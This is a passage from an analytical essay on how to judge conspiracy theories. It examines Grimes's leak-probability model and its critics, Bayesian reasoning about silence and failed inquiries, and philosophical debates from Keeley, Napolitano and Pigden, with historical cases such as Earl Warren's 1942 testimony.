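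Since the hazard can't exceed 1 per unit of time, the chance of exposure in the yearly version takes at least ln 20 (about 2.996) years to reach 95%, even for a secret shared by everyone on Earth. Under the formula, a secret would have a 37% chance of surviving a year even if every conspirator were certain to talk within it. This explains why the four largest plots in the table all take between three and four years to reach 95%, though the largest has over 300,000 more people than the smallest of the four.

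Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the same formula to the pandemic but counted in weeks. He rounded the yearly leak rate to 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ per week. At that rate, a plot among 52,765 staff of public health bodies would take 740 weeks to reach a 95% chance of exposure. A plot among 886,640 drug-company employees would take 45 weeks, and one among 2.1 million telecoms workers, supposedly hiding harm from 5G, would take 20. When he added researchers to the health bodies' plot as they published on COVID-19, the time fell from 740 weeks to 97.

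So a secret kept by drug companies lasts 3.17 years in the 2016 article but 45 weeks in the 2021 one. The extra staff explain little of the difference:

| Method | 714,000 people | 886,640 people |
|---|---|---|
| Grimes's formula, in years | 165 weeks | 160 weeks |
| Grimes's formula, in weeks | 56 weeks | 45 weeks |
| Hazard of Np, at the 2021 leak rate | 55 weeks | 44 weeks |

Calculating by week cuts the estimated time before a leak by about two thirds, and the result is close to the right answer because leaks are rare within any one week. The mistake therefore made every large plot in the 2016 results look safer than it should have, but it had little effect on small plots. Using Np throughout would lower the leak rate estimated from PRISM by 6%, to 3.85 × 10⁻⁶. Plots of fewer than 30,000 people would then appear very slightly safer than in the original results, and larger ones less safe.

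### How many people would have to know

Counting all of NASA assumes that everyone there would have known about a hoax. In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith (2019) objects that this confuses a plot's size with its structure, because many people who work for a plot may not realise it. Lee Basham, whom Hagen quotes, adds that modern institutions are strongly hierarchical and that their senior members are experienced in controlling information.

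Secret projects often rely on compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that most participants do not know its purpose. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wore badges that showed their clearance. The Nuclear Museum explains that construction workers and low-level engineers learned only what their jobs required, while leading scientists with white badges generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Setting N at 130,000 would therefore greatly overstate how many people could have revealed that goal.

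Compartmentalisation did not stop people on the atomic bomb project from talking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, or about one for every 87 people employed at the peak. But compartmentalisation does limit how much each person can reveal. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described it as a way to limit the damage from any one leak.

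Hagen suggests that a moon hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth, about a thousandth of the number that Grimes assumed. He also imagines that a group of scientists at the drug company Merck happens to find a cure for cancer and the management suppresses it. Most of Merck's staff would have no way of finding out, and the employees of seven rival companies would know even less.

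Grimes anticipated this objection in 2016. He conceded that some political plots might need only a few people who know the secret, but argued that a scientific plot would have to recruit most of the field, because others working on the same subject would notice if a few scientists falsified their data. In 2021 he wrote that the argument from compartmentalisation "fails utterly" for medical and scientific plots, because researchers check one another's claims.

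The strength of this reply depends on who else can collect the evidence. It is strong for climate change, where many groups make their own measurements. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) cites an estimate that about 150,000 scientists published on the subject between 1991 and 2015. Even if only half of them knew of a fraud, 75,000 people would share the secret, and Grimes's yearly formula gives a 95% chance that it would come out within about 11 years. The reply also has some force against the claim that the moon landings were faked, since geologists outside NASA have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

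The reply is weaker against the Merck story, because outsiders have no data to check. But for that story to be true, every other laboratory looking for a cancer treatment would have to miss the same cure, and Merck's rivals would make a fortune by finding it. The reply also supports counting the scientists who handle the evidence, not a company's drivers and sales staff. For climate change, that means using 29,083 published scientists rather than 405,000, and gives an estimate of 27 years. The larger figure includes members of general scientific societies, whatever they work on.

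Hagen doubts that scientists check one another so well, especially when a result is what everybody hoped for. He cites a US Institute of Medicine review that started with 32 studies and found only four of much use for judging whether the childhood vaccination schedule as a whole is linked to autism and related disorders. He argues that a couple of manipulated studies might have swayed the conclusion. That is plausible for a question with so few studies, but his argument does not apply to the much better-known claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which researchers in several countries have tested and refuted with separate data.

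He also describes a milder climate theory, in which a few rich organisations shape scientists' incentives so that the field becomes too pessimistic without anyone inventing data. The leak argument doesn't apply to this theory, because the scientists would have no secret to reveal. But the milder theory no longer includes the claim that most climate scientists are lying.

### A few hundred people over fifty years

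Suppose Hagen is right about the moon hoax, and 300 people kept the secret for 50 years. The chance that it would have come out is 6% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 97% at his highest. The rate based on the FBI laboratory's longer duration falls in between and gives a chance of 27%.

So the model is almost no help in judging whether plots of this size would leak. Ross shows that it can also imply very long-lasting secrecy, calculating that a secret shared by 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure at the lowest rate and 124 years at the highest. Several famous theories have versions this small. In one that Ross describes, a few senior CIA officers arrange Kennedy's murder, and Allen Dulles, a former head of the agency, then steers the official inquiry away from them. Keeley argued that such plots have to grow, because each investigation that finds nothing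 must then be part of the cover-up. Ross answers that conspirators can fool investigators instead of recruiting them.

Other theories can't work with only a few conspirators. If the Earth were flat, the space agencies of rival governments would have to be lying about it together. Holocaust deniers have to dismiss over 50,000 recorded interviews, most of them with Jewish survivors, as well as the evidence that four Allied governments presented at Nuremberg.

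The 6% figure is also too low, because it combines a small head count for the hoax (N) with a leak rate (p) that assumes all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM. Dentith objects that counting everybody was charitable when estimating p but not when judging the alleged plots. The two exaggerations tend to cancel out, because the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. If one in a hundred NSA employees knew about PRISM and one in a hundred NASA employees would have known about a hoax, p is a hundred times higher, N is a hundred times lower, and the time to reach 95% is still 3.68 years.

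The objection therefore succeeds only if the share of people who knew would have been smaller at NASA than it was at the NSA. Three hundred out of 411,000 is a very small share, about 0.07%. Whether it is small enough depends on how many people knew about PRISM:

| NSA staff who knew about PRISM | Leak rate p, per year | Chance that 300 hoaxers are exposed within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 6% |
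| 3,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 46% |
| 300 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.7% |

Robbins thinks the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. A critic who agrees with him about the NSA cannot also use the 6% to defend the theory of a small moon hoax.

The people who exposed Grimes's three secrets, however, were not really conspirators. Dentith points out that Edward Snowden and the other two whistleblowers came across wrongdoing they had not taken part in. Hagen concludes that the relevant number is how many people are in a position to find out, which is larger than the number in the plot, smaller than the number in the institution and probably impossible to measure. He still accepts that a larger plot is more likely to come out than a smaller one, other things being equal.

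### Why the leak rate varies

Secrets shared by the same number of people are seldom equally likely to leak, because people have different reasons to talk. Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if members lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, accepts that a highly defectible plot from which nobody has defected deserves some suspicion, but adds that what defectors stand to lose or gain can change with the government, and that some conspirators may threaten to kill them. A single p taken from the NSA cannot account for these differences. Ross doubts that anyone could measure the right value, since an experiment would need dishonest volunteers and penalties harsh enough to ruin their lives.

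Ross also questions the assumption of independence. A conspirator who can threaten the others makes them all more likely to stay silent, and a person who has kept a secret for years will probably go on keeping it.

A secret that has already lasted half a century is unlikely to come out next year, even if most secrets like it came out long ago. Suppose that a plot of 300 people is equally likely to have the lowest or the highest of the three leak rates. Its chance of coming out in the first 50 years is about 52%. If it stays secret that long, by Bayes' rule it is 97% likely to have the lowest rate, and its chance of coming out in the next 50 years is only about 9%.

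### What silence is evidence for

When a plot's chance of exposure reaches 95%, Ross treats the remaining 5% as the probability that the conspiracy theory is true, given the number of people it needs. This confuses a likelihood with a posterior, as Anna could have done with her friends' excuses. The 5% is the probability of silence if the plot exists. If it doesn't exist, there is nothing to leak and silence is certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.05, and silence divides the odds on the theory by 20. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 99 should move to 1 to 1,980, unless those odds already allowed for the silence.

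Ross is right that other evidence could outweigh the silence. Winning the lottery is far less likely than one in 20, but people who see their numbers drawn rightly believe they have won. For the largest plots, however, the ratio is far lower than one in 20. Under the model, the chance that 411,000 people would have kept quiet for 50 years is about two in a billion billion. A model based on three cases shouldn't be trusted at such extremes, and the chance that its assumptions are wrong is much greater than two in a billion billion.

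The absence of a leak is much stronger evidence against some versions of a theory than others. It all but rules out a moon hoax known to everyone at NASA, but at the lowest leak rate it reduces the odds of a hoax known to 300 people by only 6%. A believer who accepts the leak argument can therefore claim that only 300 people knew, but then has to explain how they deceived the other 410,700.

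## What it costs to explain away contrary evidence

When investigators look for a plot and find nothing, people who still believe in it usually discount the result by saying that the conspirators fooled the investigators or recruited them. Sometimes this is true, but it is an additional claim with its own probability. If a second and a third investigation also find nothing, believers have to explain those results away too.

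### From one federal agency to the national press

Keeley traces this process in theories about the Oklahoma City bombing. The theories began with errant data that seemed to contradict the official account, such as McVeigh's missing licence plates. Jim Keith's book lists other oddities. McVeigh had given a motel his real name and address just before the bombing. He was carrying a loaded pistol but let a trooper walk up to his car. After his arrest, he gave his address as a property belonging to the brother of his alleged accomplice, Terry Nichols.

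The official account also left some things unexplained. Early news reports said that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF), a federal agency with an office in the building, had received a warning. Keith added that none of the agency's employees were inside when the bomb went off. Investigators published a sketch of a second suspect, "John Doe #2", whom they never caught.

The theory that McVeigh was a fall guy explains all of this. Two years earlier, the BATF had botched a raid on a religious sect's compound in Waco, Texas. On this theory, it wanted to repair its reputation by catching terrorists at the last moment. It was watching McVeigh's group, perhaps through an informer, John Doe #2, but it lost track of them and the bomb went off. McVeigh had helped to build the bomb without knowing the exact plan, so when a trooper happened to arrest him, the agency let him take the blame.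 Keeley finds parts of this plausible because undercover agents had incited people to commit crimes before, and law-enforcement agencies had covered up their own incompetence.

At least one of the errant data was false, though. Luke Franey, a BATF agent, was in the agency's ninth-floor office during the explosion and survived. Anyone who looks for loose ends will also find some, because no account of a historical event is ever complete, as Boudry points out in *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories*, an article for the Blog of the APA. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dentith defends conspiracy theorists on similar grounds, arguing that scientists and historians also pick out part of the evidence as important, so people who question the official account of 9/11 are doing nothing unusual.

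If every account has loose ends, their existence is hardly evidence for either side. The BATF theory has some too. Michael Fortier, whom the government also accused of taking part, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and testified against McVeigh. McVeigh himself told two journalists that he had carried out the bombing, and their book was published in 2001, the year he was executed. A believer can reply that Fortier wanted a lighter sentence and that McVeigh wanted to be famous, but defenders of the official account can explain the licence plates just as easily.

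Keeley is more concerned with how believers explain the investigations that followed. The FBI and other agencies investigated the bombing and reported no BATF plot, so a believer has to suppose that they joined the cover-up. The believer also has to suppose that reporters came across the plot and kept quiet. A theory that began with a few agents and their superiors now includes much of the federal government and the national press. Keeley says the theory should become less believable as it grows.

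### Why Keeley does not object that the theory is unfalsifiable

Critics often complain that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could refute them. Keeley thinks this complaint is reasonable only when nobody is interfering with the investigation. Nixon and Oliver North tried to divert the people investigating them, and had the resources to do it. Anyone who gave up a theory as soon as the evidence went against it would have stopped suspecting a conspiracy in Watergate and Iran-Contra too early.

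Keeley's own objection is about trust. Most people have never checked that a platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. They rely on a system of publication, peer review and professional reputation, much as they rely on reporters and official investigators for public events. The more of these sources a theory's defenders have to dismiss, the less reason they have to believe anything. Keeley quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson, who argued of Holocaust denial that a conspiracy that could deceive everyone about six million deaths could deceive them about anything, including whether the Second World War took place.

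Distrust can also undermine the theory's own evidence. The claim that the BATF had a warning came from news reports. If the press is part of the cover-up, a believer needs a reason to trust those reports but not the later ones. Perhaps the conspirators failed to stop the early reports in time, but that is another assumption.

Pigden, in *Complots of Mischief*, replies that we can distrust some people without distrusting everyone. He argues this partly through a blank-verse dialogue between Keeley and Shakespeare's Coriolanus, a Roman general. In the play, two tribunes secretly organise the crowd against Coriolanus, who correctly suspects a plot. Pigden's Keeley warns him that without trust he can't even know his own name, since he learned it from his mother. Coriolanus answers that some men lie, but that doesn't mean all men do, and he sees no reason to think his mother is a liar. In a footnote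 on the Oklahoma City bombing, Pigden says he can have a low opinion of the truthfulness of both the BATF and the FBI without lapsing into general scepticism.

Pigden is right that the collapse Keeley describes threatens only very large theories. The philosopher Juha Räikkä divides political conspiracy theories into local, global and total ones, by how much they explain, and the BATF theory is far from total. But a theory can become very improbable long before it makes all knowledge impossible. Keeley offers no way to measure this, suggesting instead that people follow a theory over time and reach some consensus about when it needs "more skepticism than we can stomach", but Bayes' rule allows a more exact answer.

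### The price of a corrupt inquiry

Suppose that the probability of some cover-up is 10% before anyone has investigated it. Then an official inquiry looks into the matter and finds nothing. If there was no plot, the probability of this result is 0.95, since inquiries occasionally report plots that don't exist. If there was a plot, the conspirators may have corrupted the inquiry, which has a probability of 0.1, and a corrupt inquiry is certain to find nothing. Otherwise the inquiry is honest and misses the plot with probability 0.2. So

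P(nothing found | plot) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The likelihood ratio is 0.28 / 0.95, or about 0.295. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 0.295 to 9, and the probability of a plot falls from 10% to 3.2%.

A believer may feel that the result should have made no difference, because a corrupt inquiry would have found nothing anyway. That assumes the inquiry was certain to find nothing if there was a plot (a likelihood of 1), which would raise the probability of a plot slightly, to 10.5%. But the likelihood is 1 only for the more specific claim that there was a plot and the plotters corrupted the inquiry. That claim has a prior of only 1%, which rises to 1.1% after the inquiry. The rest of the probability of a plot, about 2%, is the probability that there was one and honest investigators missed it.

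If there was a plot, the inquiry's failure to find it raises the chance that the investigators were corrupt from 10% to 36%. The believer can reasonably trust the inquiry less on that assumption, but makes a mistake by not also becoming less confident that there was a plot.

With three inquiries, it matters whether the conspirators had to corrupt each one separately. If they did, the probability that all three find nothing, given a plot, is 0.28³, or 0.022. If there was no plot, it is 0.95³, or 0.857. The probability of a plot is then 0.3%. But perhaps one act of corruption, again with a probability of 0.1, would have been enough to control all three. In that case the calculation is

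P(nothing found three times | plot) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107

and the probability of a plot is 1.4%, nearly five times as high.

| Inquiries that find nothing | Probability of a plot if each needs separate corruption | Probability of a plot if one corruption covers all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | less than 0.0001% | 1.8% |

So a believer who keeps having to explain away evidence does better to blame a single culprit powerful enough to control everybody. Three separate excuses each divide the theory's probability by ten, while one excuse that covers everything divides it by ten only once. After that, further inquiries that find no plot raise the probability slightly, from 1.4% to 1.8% by the tenth, because honest inquiries sometimes report a plot by mistake, while corrupt ones never do.

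The second column of probabilities is too high, because it assumes that someone able to control three inquiries is as easy to find as someone able to control one. If the chance of such control is 1%, the probability of a plot after three inquiries is 0.23%, which is lower than with separate corruption. In this example, blaming a single culprit leaves the plot more probable than blaming separate corruption only if the chance of such control is above about 1.4%. This result fits Boudry's rule of thumb, in the Blog of the APA, that one should give up the theory once saving it means making the conspirators extraordinarily clever and incredibly powerful.

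The 0.1 probability of a corrupt inquiry is also debatable, and sometimes it is much too low. In August 1972 Nixon announced that his counsel, John Dean, had investigated Watergate and found that nobody then employed in the White House was involved. Dean was helping to run the cover-up. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion, and thought a guilty White House would be 90% likely to control such an inquiry, would lower that suspicion only to 9.7% when the inquiry found nothing. An investigation by the suspects is very weak evidence, so ignoring this one was not unreasonable.

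The result also depends on how often honest investigators miss a real plot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keeley later argued that finding no evidence doesn't prove there is none, particularly when people may be hiding it. But he argued that a theory becomes less credible if a diligent search fails where similar searches in similar cases have succeeded. In the example, honest inquiries miss one plot in five. If they missed four in five, a single inquiry that found nothing would lower the probability from 10% only to about 9%.

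Conspirators do hide evidence, but the likelihoods already allow for this because even an honest inquiry may miss a well-hidden plot. Someone who thinks 0.28 is too low can argue for a higher number by showing, for example, who appointed the investigators or which documents they never saw. But the believer can't use the inquiry's failure to find anything as the only reason to call it corrupt, and then treat its corruption as certain.

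### Excuses that lead to discoveries

An assumption added to explain away evidence may later turn out to be true, and then the theory regains the plausibility it lost. The philosopher Steve Clarke used Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes to separate theories that recover in this way from theories that don't. A research programme has a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists change to protect the core. The programme is progressive if it makes successful new predictions, and degenerating if its supporters only keep adjusting it to cope with evidence that has already gone against it.

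The predictions can be about the past, as long as nobody has checked them yet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clarke cites the Watergate theory as a progressive programme, because it led the reporters to predict correctly how the people involved had behaved and would behave. His example of a degenerating programme is the theory that Elvis Presley faked his funeral. If Elvis were alive, one might expect his relatives to behave oddly, but the theory produced no confirmed predictions of that kind.

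The inquiry example shows how much a successful prediction can raise a theory's probability. After three inquiries that one act of corruption could have covered, the chance that a plot existed and corrupted them is 1.3%. Suppose a believer now predicts that bank records will show secret payments to the people who ran the inquiries. The chance of finding such payments is 0.5 if those people were corrupt and 0.005 otherwise. If the payments turn up, the probability of a corrupt plot rises from 1.3% to 56%. If a search finds none, it falls to about 0.6%, and a believer who then says the money must have been in cash adds another claim without making the plot more probable.

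Pigden objects that Clarke offered no evidence that conspiracy theories usually degenerate. He says the claim is obviously false unless Clarke meant only the notorious ones, because historians accept a vast number of theories about plots. He also has Coriolanus say that an untested theory hasn't degenerated. Coriolanus thinks the tribunes' go-betweens would confess if somebody questioned them, but nobody has, so his theory has not yet failed a test.

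It is also hard to say when a programme has degenerated. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, and at first they had good reason to, since a similar search had found Neptune. Lakatos's distinction describes well how a theory is doing, but it doesn't tell us when to abandon it. With Bayes' rule, no cutoff is needed, because each failure lowers the theory's probability a little. Clarke later moved away from generalism, the general suspicion of conspiracy theories, and concluded in a 2024 paper that it should be rejected, as Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win; study examines conspiracy theories* reports.

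### Beliefs that no evidence could change

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, looks at the extreme case, in which a believer would dismiss any contrary evidence as the conspirators' work. She calls such a belief self-insulated and proposes keeping the term "conspiracy theory" for beliefs of this kind. Under her definition, if two people believe the same story about a plot but only one would dismiss all contrary evidence this way, only that person has a conspiracy theory.

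Her example of a belief that is not self-insulated is that acupuncture cures most diseases and drug companies are hiding the proof. Someone who believes this may still have doubts after acupuncture fails to cure their flu, or after learning that their information came from an unreliable source. For a self-insulated belief in a conspiracy C, by contrast,

P(C | E) = P(C)

for every piece of counter-evidence E that the believer might meet in normal circumstances. (Napolitano excludes time travel, mind reading and omniscient oracles.)

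A rational person's belief in a conspiracy could withstand all contrary evidence in two ways. The person could be certain of the conspiracy, since no evidence lowers a probability of 1, but nobody can rationally be certain that a secret plot took place. Or the evidence could be irrelevant, because it is just as probable whether or not there was a plot. Napolitano argues that all contrary evidence could be irrelevant in this way only if the theory is extremely vague.

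She compares two versions of the inside-job theory of 9/11. In one, the attacks were simply part of a conspiracy by people who are hiding the truth. If investigators find no explosives, a believer can say that they are lying or that the plotters used some other method. In the other, government officials had an explosive called nano-thermite planted in the towers' steel beams. This version implies that the explosive left residue and that somebody carried a very large amount of material into the buildings unnoticed. If the residue is missing, this version becomes less probable. A believer can save it by making ad hoc changes that bring more people into the cover-up.

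A believer can't make a conspiracy theory both specific and immune to evidence. If the culprit is all-powerful, the theory is vague, because such a culprit could have arranged any evidence, and so the theory gives no reason to expect one thing rather than another.

If failing to find a piece of evidence can't lower a theory's probability, finding it can't raise that probability either. For example, if finding no explosives is irrelevant to the theory, then finding explosives would have been irrelevant too. A believer who says that nothing could count against the theory must therefore accept that nothing counts in its favour, and can rely only on its prior probability. This is a better reason to dismiss vague theories than Napolitano's main one, which is that they explain little. A claim can explain little and still be probable, like the bare claim that somebody conspired to poison Litvinenko.

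People sometimes have good reasons to distrust a source. Napolitano imagines a woman who thinks that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If she already had independent reasons to distrust doctors, scientists and the press, she could rationally ignore what they say about vaccines. But if she decides that they are corrupt only because they contradict her, she is using her belief to dismiss the evidence against it. Their testimony should have lowered her confidence at least a little.

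Another difficulty, which Keeley has raised, is that conspirators can read a theory about themselves and change their behaviour so that its predictions fail. Napolitano accepts this but answers that they can't change what they have already done. A theory about how they blew up a building makes claims about the past, which evidence can still contradict. If they could tamper with all the evidence, she thinks we should suspend judgement rather than believe in the plot.

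Scientists also protect their theories with auxiliary hypotheses, and in a conference talk Clarke (2026) asked what makes an appeal to a cover-up different. One difference is that a vague claim of a cover-up, such as "the authorities are lying", is compatible with anything the authorities might report. An unseen planet, by contrast, could pull Uranus off course only in certain ways, so astronomers could have observed many movements that no such planet would explain. But a claim of a cover-up can be just as specific. People could check the claim that the White House was paying the Watergate burglars to keep quiet, for example.

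### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

Some people go further and treat the lack of evidence for a plot as evidence that it exists. Earl Warren, who later became Chief Justice of the United States and a champion of civil liberties, did so in February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. He was then California's attorney general and was testifying to a committee of Congress about whether to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast.

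California had seen no sabotage since the war began. Warren (1942), in *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, called this absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Many people thought it meant that nobody was planning any sabotage, but it convinced Warren, more than perhaps any other factor, that enemy agents were waiting for a set date, as they had before Pearl Harbor and the invasion of France. The hearing's chairman agreed that the saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now".

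If quiet weeks are a sign of a coming attack, then sabotage would have to be a sign that no attack was coming. This follows from the rules of probability. For any hypothesis H and any observation E that may or may not occur,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The present probability of H is the average of its probability after seeing E and its probability after not seeing E, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one outcome would raise the probability of H, the other must lower it. Yudkowsky calls this the conservation of expected evidence.

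There is a better argument than Warren's that the quiet was slightly worrying. Suppose there were three possibilities: nobody was planning sabotage, a few individuals were ready to commit it on their own, or a disciplined organisation was waiting for a signal. Eleven quiet weeks would be certain in the first case, unlikely in the second (0.2, say) and likely in the third (0.9). With made-up priors, Bayes' rule gives:

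| | Before | After eleven quiet weeks | If there had been sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody planning sabotage | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Individuals acting alone | 30% | 8% | 96% |
| An organisation waiting | 10% | 12% | 4% |

In this example, the quiet weeks make an organised attack slightly more probable because they nearly rule out lone saboteurs. But they also cut the total probability that anyone was planning sabotage from 40% to 20%. Warren noticed only the small increase and made it his main reason for alarm.

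He came close to accepting the other half of the argument when he told the committee that sporadic sabotage would have put the authorities so much on the alert that no serious attack could have succeeded later. Still, it is hard to believe that he would have seen sabotage at an aircraft factory as a reason to let Japanese Americans stay. If he would have favoured removing them either way, the lack of sabotage was not really one of his reasons.

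Warren made the same mistake about informers. He had asked some forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyal activities. None could recall a case, which Warren found "almost unbelievable", since Germans and Italians often came forward. But Japanese residents who knew of no disloyal activities would have had nothing to report. He also had maps showing Japanese residents near "virtually every feasible landing beach", as well as near railways, highways, power lines and reservoirs. With a list that long, almost any group of farmers in coastal California would have been near something on it.

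Other officials reasoned the same way. General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, had written a week earlier that the absence of sabotage was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. The army then removed about 120,000 people from their homes, most of them American citizens. According to a federal commission's report published by the National Park Service, the government conceded at every point that it had no evidence of actual sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast at the time. Warren later said that he deeply regretted the removal order and his own testimony. In a passage quoted in the magazine VQR, he wrote that it had been wrong to act so impulsively "without positive evidence of disloyalty".

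## The case for judging each conspiracy theory on its own evidence

A conspiracy theory is less credible if it needs thousands of accomplices or several corrupt inquiries, but many real plots needed neither. Karl Popper made a broader objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He attacked "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought believers in this view had replaced Homer's gods, whose scheming decided the Trojan War, with powerful men. He accepted that conspiracies are "typical social phenomena" but thought few succeed.

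Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited*, replied that nobody believes the theory Popper refuted. Taken literally, that theory holds that plotters cause everything that happens in society, that events turn out just as they planned, and that their plotting is the whole explanation. Even believers in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the forged record of a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world, thought that the plotters needed banks and influence. Pigden remarks that if the Elders had been a few poor old men in a Brooklyn bar, their plans would have come to nothing. Politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must think that plots can fail.

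People who prefer to explain history by blunders make a similar mistake, because many blunders are failed conspiracies. In August 1991 hard-line communists plotted to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and instead hastened the end of the Soviet Union, so any history of the Soviet collapse has to include their plot. Other plots succeed. In 1688 a group of English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, William raised an army without revealing what it was for, and James II's leading officers arranged in advance to desert him. Even if these plotters didn't get everything they wanted in the long run, their plot still counts as a success, because hardly any plan has ever met that standard.

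Pigden tests Popper's argument on a case from 1727. When George II came to the throne that year, he delayed announcing his chief minister, and the rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a much larger income. Lord Hervey, a courtier who wrote memoirs of the reign, could not tell whether the delay was a scheme or indecision. Popper's argument cannot settle which it was, but the Duke of Newcastle's papers help. They show that Robert Walpole, supposedly in disgrace, discussed the royal income with the king one day after news of the old king's death reached England. Walpole kept his job, and Pigden thinks there probably was a plot.

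This reply works better against people who quote Popper than against Popper himself, whose main point was that social scientists should study unintended consequences. Pigden partly concedes this by calling people who dismiss every plot "vulgar Popperians".

### What a ban on conspiracy theories would cost

In a later paper, *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, Pigden attacks the rule that people should neither believe nor investigate conspiracy theories. He first argues that anyone who trusts history books and news reports believes many conspiracy theories, because these sources describe coups, assassinations, bribery and death squads, all of which take secret planning. Anyone who thinks the reports are mostly false presumably believes that somebody conspired to fake them. Only people who take no interest in public affairs can avoid both positions.

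Pigden then considers what would happen if people followed the rule consistently. They could believe that there was gunpowder under Parliament in 1605, but not that Guy Fawkes and his friends put it there. In 1938 a Moscow court tried a group of prominent communists for plotting against the Soviet state. Either the defendants had conspired or Stalin and his officials had conspired to frame them, and people who followed the rule could believe neither. Keeley had warned that believing very large conspiracy theories could destroy trust in testimony. Pigden answers that refusing to believe any would do comparable damage to history, and calls this refusal a form of "self-mutilation".

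The rule would also protect people who commit crimes in secret. Pigden's examples include the British government's attempt in the 1980s to stop a former intelligence officer, Peter Wright, from publishing his memoir *Spycatcher* in Australia. At the trial, the lawyer Malcolm Turnbull suggested that the government had secretly allowed a friendlier author to publish similar revelations. The cabinet secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and "quite untrue". Pigden thinks Turnbull was probably right. In 2005 Tony Blair also used the phrase "conspiracy theory" to dismiss a report that President Bush had talked of bombing the headquarters of the broadcaster al-Jazeera. At the time, the Attorney General was prosecuting the people who had leaked the memo on which the report was based.

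Officials can also spread conspiracy theories. Shields (2022), in *Rethinking conspiracy theories*, complains that critics focus on theories from outside the dominant institutions and neglect those from inside. For example, a general and a state attorney general put forward the theory that Japanese Americans were waiting for a signal to begin sabotage, and the army acted on it.

Pigden's formal argument against the rule has a weak step, though, because it assumes that any policy that would stop us from believing important truths is irrational. Every cautious policy does that. Courts that demand proof beyond reasonable doubt let some guilty people go, and we accept this because a lower standard would convict more innocent people. A policy of distrusting conspiracy theories is irrational only if the truths it makes people miss matter more than the mistakes it prevents.

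### Generalism and particularism

Taylor and Buenting (2010) named the two sides of this dispute in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*. They defined generalism as the view that the rationality of conspiracy theories "can be assessed without considering particular conspiracy theories". They defended particularism, which denies this. Hagen (2022) says in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* that most philosophers who have written several articles on the subject are particularists, whether or not they use the word. One of them, Basham, objects in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism* that generalism "tells us what to think before we've thought about it".

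Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, would drop both labels, because the neutral definition of "conspiracy theory" makes particularism obviously right, while a definition limited to irrational theories makes generalism obviously right. Two people could agree about every plot in history and how to investigate the next one, yet take opposite sides only because they define the term differently. Boudry and Napolitano prefer to speak of "lumpers", who look for patterns among bad conspiracy theories, and "splitters", who stress the differences. Most people would fall somewhere in between.

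Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, answer that particularists have argued for the neutral definition rather than simply stipulating it. They add that particularists don't all use the same definition. Coady and Hagen, for example, exclude official accounts from theirs but still want to judge the remaining theories case by case. Tsapos (2025), in *Dimensions of Conspiracy*, also defends a neutral definition, arguing that it is more useful for research than the everyday, insulting one.

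That is a good reason to use the neutral definition, but it refutes only the claim that all conspiracy theories are irrational. A critic can accept the definition and still assign a very low prior probability to most of the theories it covers.

### Why common conspiracies don't make a given theory probable

Particularists think critics set too low a prior probability that a conspiracy theory is true. In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, Coady criticises two legal scholars who had proposed that governments infiltrate groups that promote such theories. He says the widespread assumption that conspiracy theories tend to be false is itself false and unjustified. Pigden accepts that a policy of ignoring conspiracy theories would make sense if they were much more likely to be false than other explanations of the same events, but he denies that they are, because people often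 conspire.

Even if people conspire often, most conspiracy theories could still be false. If one major event in ten involves a conspiracy, but each event attracts five incompatible conspiracy theories, then at most one theory in fifty is true. Pigden can reply that people also propose plenty of false explanations that don't involve conspiracies, so we need to look at what a particular theory requires.

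Suppose that historians have studied 10,000 deaths of politicians, disasters and attacks, and have found a conspiracy behind 1,000 of them. Most of these conspiracies were small. Only 50 had more than a hundred people in on the secret, and only two had more than a thousand people who kept it for at least ten years. (The numbers are invented.) Someone now proposes a conspiracy theory about a new event. Its prior depends on which of these groups it would belong to:

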